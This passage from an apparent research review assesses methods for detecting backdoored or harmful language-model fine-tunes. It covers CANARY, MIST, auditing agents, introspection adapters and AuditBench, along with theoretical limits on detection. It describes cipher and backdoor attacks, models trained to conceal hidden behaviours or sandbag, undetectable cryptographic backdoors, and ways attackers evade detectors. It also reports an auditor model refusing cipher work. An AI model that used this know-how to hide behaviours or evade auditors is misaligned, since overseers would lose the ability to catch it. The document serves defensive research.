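A more direct way to judge a whole fine-tune is to measure how far its hidden states have moved from the base model's. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this distance as a baseline for judging individual requests. On one backdoored model, a threshold set on ordinary prompts flagged 12% of harmful requests with the trigger and 72% of those without it. The training that planted the backdoor had also taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and refusing evidently moved its hidden states further than the backdoor did.

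Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, tries to remove irrelevant movement with a sparse autoencoder, the source of the mostly inactive features in Fomin's study. The score for a prompt is

S = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(h_tuned − h_base)))‖²,

where h_tuned and h_base are the two models' hidden states at the prompt's last token. Enc converts the difference into features, the mask sets those that seem to reflect style or formatting to zero, and Dec converts the rest back. CANARY averages S over 10 to 30 prompts and flags a fine-tune whose score is more than two standard deviations above the mean for clean fine-tunes.

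The experiments in *CANARY* support a narrower claim than its conference abstract, which claims an AUROC of 1.000 with only 1% harmful training data "across four model architectures".

| Base model | Share of harmful data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1% to 20% | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5% | At least 0.95 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | About 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10% | 1.000 |

The 1% result comes from one model with half a billion parameters and one attack, which mixed harmful medical advice into good medical advice. Parekh says that each share of harmful advice was tested with "multiple seeds" but not how many, so the number of fine-tunes behind the figure is unknown. The AUROC appears to compare scores for individual prompts, but running 30 prompts on one fine-tune still provides only one observation of a fine-tune. The reported confidence interval of 0.997 to 1.000 is therefore weak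 evidence of how well CANARY would do on new fine-tunes.

The gap between the average harmful and clean scores also grew little with the dose, from 3.28 standard deviations at 1% harmful data to 3.67 at 20%. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable dose assumes that the score rises in proportion to the harmful share, which would have made the gap about twenty times larger. Perhaps the score saturates at a very low dose, or perhaps the harmful runs differ from the clean ones in some other way, such as how their text was generated. Adding 1% of good advice generated by the same process as the harmful advice would help distinguish these explanations.

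It's also unclear how harmful the 1% models are. Parekh exaggerated the difference between each fine-tune and its base model when generating text, and found little harmful output until the harmful share reached 7.5%. Parekh calls the harm below that level latent. A tester who labels fine-tunes by behaviour might class these models as failed attacks.

### CANARY's benign tests

Parekh used two other kinds of data to check that CANARY doesn't flag every change. One gave the model a harmless legal persona and the other consisted of random tokens. CANARY's AUROC was about 0.5 for both, so it scored these fine-tunes much like clean ones. This is encouraging, because neither kind of data was part of the clean medical reference. But Parekh added them in the same proportions as the harmful advice, apparently to the same medical data, so most of the training data still resembled the reference. A fine-tune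 trained entirely on coding or translation data would be a harder test.

The abstract also claims no false positives on benign fine-tuning, but the paper gives an expected rate of up to 2.5% at its threshold. That rate assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed and that new fine-tunes resemble the clean reference. A defender using CANARY therefore needs some fine-tunes known to be clean, preferably for the same job, but no harmful examples.

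On rank-4 LoRA adapters, the AUROC was only 0.82 to 0.86, even with up to 15% harmful data. Parekh treats low rank as a way for attackers to evade detection and argues that it also limits the harm they can do, but gives no harm rates for these adapters. Many honest customers also use LoRA, so these lower figures are more relevant to them and to repositories than the AUROC of 1.000.

Parekh did check CANARY's design against attacks, testing nine layers on models fine-tuned with 5% and 10% harmful data. The AUROC was 1.000 from layer 4 onwards, and changing the number of masked features made no difference either. Using attack results to choose these settings therefore helped CANARY little on harmful medical advice, but the settings might matter more for a different attack.

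### MIST and ordinary model updates

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents MIST, which learns how a model's activations change during benign updates. The developer splits trusted data in half, trains a model on one half and fine-tunes it on the other, and repeats this 15 times with different splits. For each class the model can predict, MIST measures the distance between histograms of one layer's values before and after the update.

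With ten classes, each update gives a list x of ten distances. MIST combines them into

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the average list for the benign updates and Σ describes how the distances vary together. If there were only one distance, D² would be the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean, as in the customer-service example. MIST flags a ten-class model if D² exceeds 29.6. Benign updates would exceed that once in 1,000 times if their distances were normally distributed and 15 updates were enough to determine μ and Σ exactly, which they aren't.

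All the test models were ResNet18 image classifiers, trained on everyday objects, house numbers, traffic signs or faces. Pasini and colleagues tested eight backdoor attacks, with triggers that ranged from a visible patch to a slight warping of the image. The counts below are totals from their results.

| | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| After one update | 286 of 320 (89%) | 0 of 40 |
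| With one extra clean update first | 297 of 320 (93%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |

After the extra update, all the models had moved further from the original, so more harmful and benign models crossed the threshold. The attacks probably didn't become easier to distinguish from benign fine-tunes. The false positive rate reached 15% even though the benign task stayed the same. A new task would probably cause more false alarms, but Pasini and colleagues didn't test one. They suggest recomputing the reference when new clean data become available.

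The cut-off comes from a statistical formula, not from scores on attacks. However, Pasini and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because other layers consistently made detection worse in preliminary experiments, which must have included attacks.

MIST has not been tested on language models and would need some redesign. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, so a separate histogram for each one would be impractical.

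### When nobody may build the harmful examples

Sometimes a tester cannot lawfully make examples of the harmful class. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, therefore trained a detector for image-model adapters on a permitted proxy attribute. It made no confident misclassifications on 627 unrelated benign adapters. Detectors that looked only for novelty did worse. Their AUROC was 0.49, or chance, for the proxy class when it was held out, although it was 0.96 and 0.92 for two unfamiliar kinds of harmless content. This design can measure false alarms and detection of the proxy, but not detection of the real target.

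### What "unseen attack" means without training attacks

If a detector's training data contain no attacks, every attack is unseen in the sense that the detector was not fitted to it. But an attack family is held out only if it also had no influence on the choice of features, layer or threshold.

| Method | Choices informed by attacks | Benign conditions tested |
|---|---|---|
| WeightWatch | Probably the number of directions and the separate ranges | New prompts, but no ordinary benign fine-tunes |
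| CANARY | Layer and masking checked on the test attack | A legal persona and random tokens, apparently mixed into medical data |
| MIST | Layer | More data for the same task |

None of these tests shows that the attacks were fully held out. A developer could fix this by using backdoors to choose all the settings, freezing the settings, and then running the detector once on ciphers. The result would fairly measure performance on ciphers, even if the detector never trained on a backdoor.

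The benign test set also needs fine-tunes on unfamiliar tasks, because a detector that flags everything unfamiliar would catch new attacks but also reject harmless fine-tunes from unusual customers. If all the benign test fine-tunes came from familiar tasks, the test would show the high detection rate but not these false positives. Resetting a probe's threshold on harmless prompts, as Lee and colleagues did, carries the same risk of false positives when the next customer's prompts are different.

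A tester can check for this by leaving out one benign task at a time. For example, the 400 benign adapters that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used cover eight datasets, with 50 adapters each. A tester could set the threshold on seven datasets, count the false alarms on the eighth, and repeat until each dataset has been left out once. If the detector flags 1% of new adapters for the seven familiar tasks but 20 of the 50 for the task left out, its false positive rate on the unfamiliar task is 40%. The tester should report that figure next to the detection rate on unseen attacks. Community adapters would further test the detector on tasks that the tester didn't choose.

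## Auditing agents and models trained to report on themselves

A language model with suitable tools and instructions can audit a fine-tune without being fitted to harmful or benign examples. Egler and colleagues built such an auditor for fine-tuning providers. Another approach trains an adapter that makes a fine-tune describe its own learned behaviour. Both have caught attacks they weren't trained on, but the tests included few or no benign fine-tunes, so it's hard to say how often they would raise false alarms.

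### How an audit works

The auditor is Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to investigate a fine-tuning job and give it a risk score from 0 to 10. It can use six tools, in any order, until it has enough evidence:

- Read the training examples one at a time.
- Get a summary of the whole training file from a smaller model, which reads it in chunks of 100 examples.
- Put one question to both the base model and the fine-tune.
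- Run HEx-PHI, the benchmark of harmful requests.
- Run HEx-PHI with attack-specific elicitation, by setting a system prompt, altering each request or decoding each answer.
- Run Python code, for example to write in a cipher.

In one audit, the auditor worked out a scrambled alphabet from three training examples and used it to ask the base model and the fine-tune how to make a bomb. The base model couldn't decode the question, but the fine-tune gave a harmful answer in the same cipher, which the auditor decoded.

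### Eight attacks and five benign fine-tunes

All 13 fine-tunes are GPT models trained through OpenAI's service. Egler and colleagues audited every fine-tune 20 times with each set of tools. They also published an excerpt from one audit of each fine-tune, and the table shows the rates of harmful answers and the risk scores in those excerpts.

| Fine-tune | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, elicited | Risk score |
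|---|---|---|---|
| Identity shifting | 10% | 84% | 9 |
| 1% identity-shifting data in a benign set | 2.3% | 51% | 9 |
| Walnut53 cipher | Not given | 48.7% | 9 |
| Insecure code behind a trigger | 6.3% | 40.3% | 9 |
| EndSpeak cipher | 14.3% | 34.7% | 9 |
| NOICE | 0.7% | 31.3% | 9 |
| Insecure code | 11% | None tried | 8 |
| Subliminal learning | 4.3% | None given | 6 |
| Benign: protein science | 7.3% | None given | 6 |
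| Benign: educational insecure code | 1.7% | None given | 6 |
| Benign: Kashmiri | 7% | None given | 4 |
| Benign: HelpSteer | 2.3% | None given | 3 |
| Benign: Alpaca | 7.3% | None given | 2 |

NOICE uses harmless examples to train the model to discuss safety policy and then answer anyway. HelpSteer is a collection of ordinary requests with helpful answers.

In these excerpts, the auditor gave a score of 9 exactly when it had found the condition that made the fine-tune misbehave. Several attacks looked no worse than the benign fine-tunes when tested only on plain requests. But these are single audits that Egler and colleagues selected, so they don't show how often the auditor succeeds.

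With all the tools and a threshold of 9, the auditor caught each of the eight attacks in at least some of its 20 audits. It caught subliminal learning least often. When it did, it had often suspected that the wording of the number prompts ("just the numbers") was a jailbreak, then used that wording to get harmful answers. EndSpeak was harder than Walnut53 because decoding it requires keeping track of words across a whole poem. The auditor mostly missed the attack with 1% adversarial data until it could get a summary of the whole file.

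Among the benign fine-tunes, the protein model often received high scores because the auditor judged that it was giving out false medical information. In the published excerpt, that model also answered questions about weaponising proteins, which the base model had refused to answer. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can jailbreak a benign model, and so cause the failure it reports. In an audit of the Alpaca fine-tune, the auditor used ROT13, a simple letter cipher, to ask for ways to destroy property. The base model decoded the request and refused, but the fine-tune answered.

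### Detection by tool set

The table shows the share of harmful audits flagged at three false positive rates.

| Tools | At 0% | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Plain benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Questions and data | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Questions, data, plain benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
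| Questions, data, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Questions, data, elicited benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| The same, plus summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same, plus summary and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The training data matter most to an auditing agent. An agent that could only question the models had an AUROC of 0.563, little better than chance, so this method is of little use to a repository. Extra tools didn't always help, because they raised the scores of some benign fine-tunes as well as harmful ones.

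The headline detection rate of 56.2% is fragile. It comes from a threshold of 9, which flagged 90 of the 160 harmful audits and one of the 100 benign ones. The benign audits covered only five fine-tunes. If one more of them had scored 9, a provider with a strict 1% limit on false positives would have had to raise the threshold to 10, which would have flagged only about 6% of the harmful audits.

This probably also explains why adding Python appeared to help so much at a 1% false positive rate. The two tool sets did almost equally well at a 5% rate, so the gap at 1% depends on how the auditor scored about five benign audits out of 100, which could easily be chance.

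### How far the attacks were held out

The auditor wasn't trained on the eight attacks, and its main prompts don't name any of them. Egler and colleagues say they kept the prompts generic to suit new attacks as well. They prompt the auditor to check whether the fine-tune refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful answers would be usable, and whether the problem extends beyond one subject.

The auditor's tools are less neutral because they suit particular attacks. The elicited benchmark lets the auditor set the system prompt, alter the request and decode the answer, which it needs to do for persona attacks, backdoors and ciphers. The tool's documentation describes it as a way to encode prompts and add backdoor triggers. If the auditor received this description, as agents normally do, it had been told about ciphers and backdoors. A backdoor that appears only after several turns of conversation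 would be a harder test, since the auditor can ask only single-turn questions.

The auditor had probably also trained on descriptions of some of the attacks. Egler and colleagues suggest that one reason it scored high on the backdoor is that Sonnet 4 had likely trained on documents about "sleeper agents", a common name for backdoored models. Researchers first described subliminal learning in July 2025, however, two months after Anthropic released Sonnet 4. The auditor's low detection rate on that attack might reflect this unfamiliarity, but lists of numbers also contain very little for an auditor to notice, and results on one attack can't separate the two explanations.

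The choice of tool set is another source of leakage, because Egler and colleagues compared all nine sets on the same 13 fine-tunes they used for the headline result. The full set does best at a false positive rate of 1%, while the smaller set with the elicited benchmark does best at 0% and on AUROC. Nested validation would avoid this leakage if it also held out some of the benign fine-tunes.

Egler and colleagues also tried to distract the auditor with misleading training data. Their attempts failed, but they expect that a more skilled attacker could succeed, or could use data that the auditor can't understand.

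### Training a model to describe its fine-tuning

*Introspection Adapters* presents a method that needs no training data from the customer. It works in four steps:

1. The developer fine-tunes one base model hundreds of times, each time to give it a known behaviour.
2. The developer attaches the same new adapter to each of these fine-tunes and trains it to make the model describe that behaviour when asked a general question, such as whether it has any unusual habits.
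3. A round of preference training (DPO) teaches the adapter to favour accurate descriptions over plausible but wrong ones.
4. The developer attaches the finished adapter to a new fine-tune of the same base model and asks the same kind of question.

The known behaviours fall into eight categories.

| Category | Fine-tunes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the subject |
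| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Rules of thumb | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a medical expert who stresses safety |
| Obscured harm | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, with harmless quirks as a distraction |
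| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only if given a password |

The main adapter, for Llama-3.3-70B, uses all the categories except the last two. The researchers report that this mixture worked best overall, so they probably chose it partly based on results on their test models.

### Nine unfamiliar ciphers

The researchers tested the main adapter on nine fine-tunes with cipher attacks, each using a different cipher. Nothing in the adapter's training involved ciphers or taught a model to stop refusing. Depending on the cipher, between 7% and 28% of the answers described the real behaviour.

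Most answers were therefore wrong, and a provider would have to work out which to believe. The researchers gave all the answers to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which grouped similar ones and listed the five behaviours most likely to be real. They did this five times for each of the nine cipher fine-tunes and counted a run as successful if any of the five descriptions was right. Of the 45 runs, 26 succeeded (57.8%). Every run failed for two of the fine-tunes, so 26 of the 35 runs on the other seven succeeded (74%).

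The correct answers described the result of the attack, such as compliance with harmful requests, but never mentioned a cipher. A provider could use such an answer as a warning, but couldn't confirm it without finding the cipher some other way. An auditing agent with access to the training file might be able to find it.

This is a better held-out test than the one for the auditing agent, because the attack differs from everything in the adapter's training. But the test includes no benign fine-tunes, so it doesn't show how often the adapter would produce the same claim about a harmless model. Allowing five guesses also makes success easier. If each guess independently had a 10% chance of being right by luck, at least one would be right 41% of the time.

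False alarms may well be common. *Introspection Adapters* acknowledges that the adapter has a high false positive rate and often describes behaviours from its training that the model doesn't have. This is a little less worrying for the cipher test, because compliance with harmful requests wasn't among the trained behaviours. But about a sixth of the fine-tunes used to train the main adapter had harmful roles, and a loose description of harm might count as a match.

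The researchers could run the missing control with little extra work by attaching the adapter to the nine models saved after the attack's harmless first phase. If the adapter reported compliance with harmful requests about as often for these models as for those from the finished attacks, it would not be detecting the attack.

The closest result to a measured false alarm rate comes from another test, on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag (underperform on purpose). With an adapter whose training included sandbagging, 33.0% of the answers claimed some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models with other hidden behaviours. The difference is encouraging because ten earlier detection methods had failed on these two models. But the comparison models also had concerning behaviours, and the researchers say they had no benign models for that base model.

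### Fine-tunes from Hugging Face

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea on 213 community adapters for two base models. They ran 1,523 harmful requests through each adapted model and its base model, and recorded whether fine-tuning had made the model safer, riskier or neither in each of 13 categories of harm. They then trained introspection adapters to report these results.

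About a tenth of the fine-tunes served as the test set, and no Hugging Face user had fine-tunes in both the training and test sets. The researchers also kept four harm categories out of training. They compared a standard introspection adapter with their own version, DAIA, which takes the output of the base weights and the fine-tune's contribution as separate inputs. They also fitted a probe to the same models' hidden states. The table gives accuracy on the three-way choice for new fine-tunes.

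| Base model | Harm categories | Always the commonest label | Probe | Standard adapter | DAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Known | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | New | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | Known | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | New | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

When both the fine-tune and the category were new, the standard adapter was less accurate than always giving the most common label. DAIA did better, but its largest advantage over that rule was eight points. Accuracy slightly understates how useful the adapters are, because a rule that always gives the same label can't identify the riskier models. Both adapters and the probe beat the rule in every row on F1 scores that weight the three labels equally.

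Asking a fine-tune directly, without an introspection adapter, was worse still, with only 12.9% of answers right for new Qwen fine-tunes in known categories. The adapter clearly improves on this, but Yoshida and colleagues conclude that their classification results don't establish a practical advantage over a probe. However, a probe can't provide a written account of what the fine-tuning changed.

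This test is closer to a repository's situation than the cipher test is, because strangers made the fine-tunes for their own purposes. But the test set has only about 21 fine-tunes, too few to learn much about rare failures. The test also measures unintended changes in safety, and its labels came from plain requests, which would not reveal a deliberate backdoor.

### AuditBench and new ways to instil a behaviour

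A behaviour that a detector has seen before can be trained into a model in a new way. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) varies the training method in a benchmark of 56 fine-tunes of Llama-3.3-70B. The fine-tunes cover 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Each behaviour appears in four fine-tunes, made by varying two training choices.

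Half the fine-tunes learned the behaviour from transcripts of 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had behaved that way.

The second choice is how to train the model not to confess. Supervised training uses rewritten answers that reveal nothing. KTO also penalises the original confessions, and produces models that confess less.

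An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions each model using one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and supervised concealment, but in only 22.2% on those trained with transcripts and KTO. With the best tool, a second model writes many prompts, and the audited model continues them as raw text, without the usual chat format. The agent succeeded with this tool in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained with documents. The tool's overall average was 58.0%, which implies only about 31% on the models trained with transcripts. Continuing raw text closely resembles training on documents, so the tool's success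 seems to depend on how the behaviour was trained into the model.

Tools that read or alter activations show a similar dependence. The table gives the average change in the agent's success rate, in percentage points, when it had one of five such tools in addition to ordinary chat.

| | Supervised concealment | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | Less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

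Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models that covered six behaviours and both ways of instilling them. All 12 had supervised concealment, so KTO was new to the tools. On KTO models, the tools hurt the agent's performance more than they helped it. The comparison is with an agent that audited the same models without the tool, so the greater difficulty of auditing KTO models can't alone explain the result.

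The published averages include the 12 development models. One of the two case studies also uses a development model, and in that study a tool based on sparse autoencoders raised detection of opposition to AI regulation from one to eight of 16 runs. The other case study, on a behaviour that favours Anthropic researchers, is stronger evidence because none of its models were used in development. There, a tool that makes the model write the user's side of the conversation led to success in 15 and 14 of 16 runs.

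*Introspection Adapters* reports that an agent with the main adapter succeeded in 59% of runs on this benchmark, compared with 53% for the next best tool. But the current version of *AuditBench* gives 58.0% for its best tool, so the adapter's lead may now be only about one percentage point. The two papers may also have used different versions of the agent.

A smaller experiment measured the drop from known to unknown kinds of behaviour more directly. An adapter for Qwen3-14B trained on seven categories of behaviour correctly described new behaviours from those categories in 64.4% of answers, but AuditBench behaviours in only about 10%. Increasing the number of training categories from one to five raised the AuditBench figure from 1.9% to 10.0%, and adding more didn't help.

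All the AuditBench models have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark measures how well an auditor identifies a problem that is known to exist, and it can favour auditors that readily report harm. In another comparison on Llama, adding the benign roles to an adapter's training lowered its average success on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that many benign examples make the adapter less likely to report harm. If so, leaving out those examples could raise the score on the 56 misbehaving models but also produce more false alarms on harmless ones.

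### Cost, consistency and the choice of auditor

An audit that uses only the training data and questions to the models takes about 24 turns and costs about $1, which a provider can easily afford when the fine-tuning itself costs $120 on average. An introspection adapter requires hundreds of fine-tunes before its first use and must be trained separately for every base model, but it then takes little compute to apply. A fitted classifier also needs labelled fine-tunes for each base model, but one like Z-PEFT is then quick to train and run.

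A classifier like Z-PEFT also gives the same adapter the same score every time, whereas repeated audits of one fine-tune can disagree. Egler and colleagues dealt with this by running ten audits and giving the results to a lead auditor, which investigated further and set the final score. With the same two tools, detection without any false positives rose from 5.6% to 49.4%. The full procedure would cost more than $10 per fine-tune. Comparing it with an average of the ten scores would show how much the lead auditor contributes.

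The accuracy of introspection adapters varies from one training run to the next. In Yoshida and colleagues' hardest test on Qwen, with five labels, the standard adapter averaged 44.1% accuracy over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points, while the probe averaged 42.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (Merrill and Medley, 2026) describes a way for attackers to make a malicious fine-tune undetectable by an introspection adapter.

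Results from auditing agents depend on the model that runs them. With the two basic tools and a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks and Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B rarely raised false alarms but failed to elicit the attacks. Egler and colleagues avoided Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, because its safeguards made it refuse to work with explicit cipher content. In two-thirds of the AuditBench runs that offered the simple text-continuation tool, the agent never used it, so a poor result can be due to the agent rather than the tool.

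Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Egler and colleagues' test with a 2026 model as the auditor. Newer models are much better at long tasks with tools, so the 2025 detection rates may well understate what an auditing agent can now do. But those models may have been trained on descriptions of all eight attacks, including subliminal learning, and of the audits. A repeat would need many more than five benign fine-tunes, and new attacks to test whether the auditor can detect ones it has not seen.

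## Limits in theory and attackers who adapt

A tester can hold out only attacks that already exist, so a held-out test estimates how well a detector does on attack families that researchers knew about and chose to include. Providers and repositories also need to know how well it will do on the next family to appear, and estimating that requires further assumptions.

### From four known families to the next

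Suppose a detector catches families A, B, C and D when its makers leave out each one in turn. The argument that it will also catch a new family, E, needs four premises:

1. The detector caught each omitted family at a threshold set in advance, with few false alarms.
2. The detector's makers used no information about the omitted family.
3. E resembles the earlier families in whatever the detector relies on.
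4. Whoever makes E doesn't design it to evade the detector.

A careful test can establish the detection rates and rule out most leakage. It provides little evidence that E will resemble the earlier families, and no evidence about how well the detector withstands attackers who try to evade it.

One statistical defence of the resemblance premise is that if all five families were random draws from one large pool, E would have only about a one in five chance of being the hardest. Even then, four successes would be weak evidence, because a detector that catches only half the families in the pool would pass all four tests about one time in 16.

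Researchers tend to use published attacks that they can get to work, rather than drawing attacks at random. The four AG News attacks in PADBench date from 2019 to 2021, while cipher training appeared in 2024 and subliminal learning in 2025. A tester in 2021 could have held out each of the AG News attacks in turn and learned almost nothing about how a detector would perform on cipher training.

The other defence is that E has to leave the same sign as the earlier families, because no attack can work without leaving it. The weight-based results offer little support for this, since Z-PEFT relied on different statistics for different backdoors. The argument is stronger for behavioural tests, since a model that helps with harmful requests has to give harmful answers at some point. But these tests assume that a model from E will give such answers in response to some trigger, cipher or system prompt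 that the tester tries.

### When a detector can learn to recognise the unfamiliar

Learning theorists call the general form of this problem out-of-distribution detection. A detector learns from examples of one familiar source, then has to separate new examples of that source from examples of a source it has never seen. For fine-tunes, an example would be one fine-tune's list of measurements, and the familiar source would be benign jobs. The problem is learnable if a single method can get as close as we like to the best possible performance on every pair of sources the theory allows, given enough familiar examples.

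*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar data for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources. The difficulty arises when some harmful fine-tunes have the same measurements as benign ones. The best decision about them then depends on how common the harmful ones are, which cannot be learned from benign examples.

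Ruling out overlap doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier customer-service example, a new update much larger than the five benign ones could be an attack or a rare kind of benign job, and the five known sizes fit both explanations. Fang and colleagues prove that learning can still fail without overlap. This result applies to detectors based on ordinary fully connected neural networks unless the number of possible inputs is finite. Their impossibility results cover AUROC as well as error rates, so choosing a better threshold wouldn't help. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

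Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show which extra assumptions make the problem learnable and whether a developer could tell in advance how many familiar examples are enough.

| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar data | Learnable? | Number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They don't overlap | Not in general | No |
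| At least a fixed distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar data have a limited spread |
| They don't overlap, and the density of one of them varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar data have a limited spread |
| They don't overlap, and the familiar data fill a region without dents or holes | Not with two or more measurements | No |
| The same, and the familiar data also have a density | Yes | No, even with a limited spread |

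The assumption of a fixed distance is the easiest to apply to fine-tunes. It would hold if every attack moved the detector's measurements at least some fixed distance outside the benign range. In the earlier example, the backdoor with an update of size 1.1 violates it. An attacker who knows the measurements can also try to stay close to the benign range, so a gap seen in today's attacks may not last.

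These theorems concern guarantees that hold for every allowed pair of sources. A real provider faces only some of those pairs, so the theorems don't show that any particular detector will fail on any particular attack. The positive results are also of limited use because they concern unfamiliar data rather than harm. A detector that met the guarantee perfectly could still flag unusual but harmless fine-tunes.

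The theory also assumes that the detector learns from familiar data alone. PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT learn from known attacks too, but this extra information helps them detect E only if E resembles those attacks. Detecting E therefore still depends on the same premise.

### Detecting every possible backdoor

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a related result about backdoors. An attacker may replace a fraction of the training examples with examples from a different distribution, and the detector has to decide whether this happened. The detector sees the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean examples, which is more information than most defenders have. Its error rate must stay at or below α for every pair of clean and backdoor distributions that overlap by at most β.

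If there are infinitely many possible training examples, no detector can guarantee an error rate below 50%, which is the same as guessing. If there are only K possible examples, the guarantee requires a training set of at least

N ≥ −L/2 + √(L²/4 + (βK − 1)L), where L = log(1/2α).

A larger training set makes detection easier because it contains more evidence. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the formula implies that detection would need about 60 examples for a small table of flower measurements and more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, it would need more than 10²²³ examples, far more than any fine-tuning dataset could contain.

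This rules out a universal guarantee, but it is less of a problem in practice than it appears from those numbers. For each detector, the theorem proves that some combination of clean data and backdoor defeats it, but that combination may be nothing like a real fine-tuning job. The definition of a backdoor also includes any sufficiently different data, whether or not training on it makes the model misbehave. An attacker who needs a working backdoor has fewer options, and the theorem doesn't establish how many of those would escape detection.

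Pichler and colleagues construct a working backdoor for a toy classifier, assuming an attacker who knows exactly what the detector measures. They accept that detection can succeed in specific scenarios. They advise designers to make explicit assumptions about the attacker or the data, and to let the attacker adapt to the defence when they test it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography gives a different kind of limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) call a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a normally trained one. They prove results for two kinds of tester.

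| | Tester who can only query the model | Tester who can read the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple types of network with one hidden layer |
| What the attacker controls | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist, which is enough for secure digital signatures | Certain problems about lattices or random graphs are hard to solve |

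To evade a tester who can only send queries, the attacker adds a check for a digital signature to the model. Inputs with a valid signature activate the backdoor, and finding one without the secret key is as hard as forging a signature. A behavioural auditor could therefore query the model for years without finding the trigger. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check from someone who reads the weights, so a defender who has the trusted base model might well notice the addition.

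The result for testers who can read the weights implies that every weight-based detector would fail on the models it covers. Those models keep the random numbers in their hidden layer and train only what comes after it. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and point out that developers normally go on to train the whole network. The proof shows that reading the weights doesn't guarantee detection in general. But it doesn't cover language models or LoRA adapters, so it gives no reason to think that today's harmful fine-tunes are undetectable.

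How the attacker inserts the backdoor also matters. A customer of a fine-tuning service normally supplies data and can't edit the weights or choose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that attackers who only poison the data would fail to make their backdoors undetectable.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a narrower result about such attackers, for cases where the secret rule that decides what counts as a trigger affects training only through the labels on the examples. A training procedure that installs this rule is then also a method for learning it, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same source, can run the same procedure and recover the rule about as accurately.

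Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule. With 10,000 trigger examples, the models learned the easier kind with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. For the harder kind, both the models and the defender stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

This result helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from investigating an incident, but a provider screening a new fine-tune has none. Kaneko also makes clear that the result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor.

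*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) shows that attackers who supply only data can also, in principle, evade checks that examine training examples one at a time.

### Attackers who know the detector

An adaptive attack comes from someone who knows about the detector and tries to evade it. The attack may still belong to a familiar family, as when an attacker disguises a known kind of backdoor. An unseen attack, such as a new cipher, may come from someone who has never heard of the detector. Leaving families out of training therefore tests a detector against new attacks, but not against deliberate evasion.

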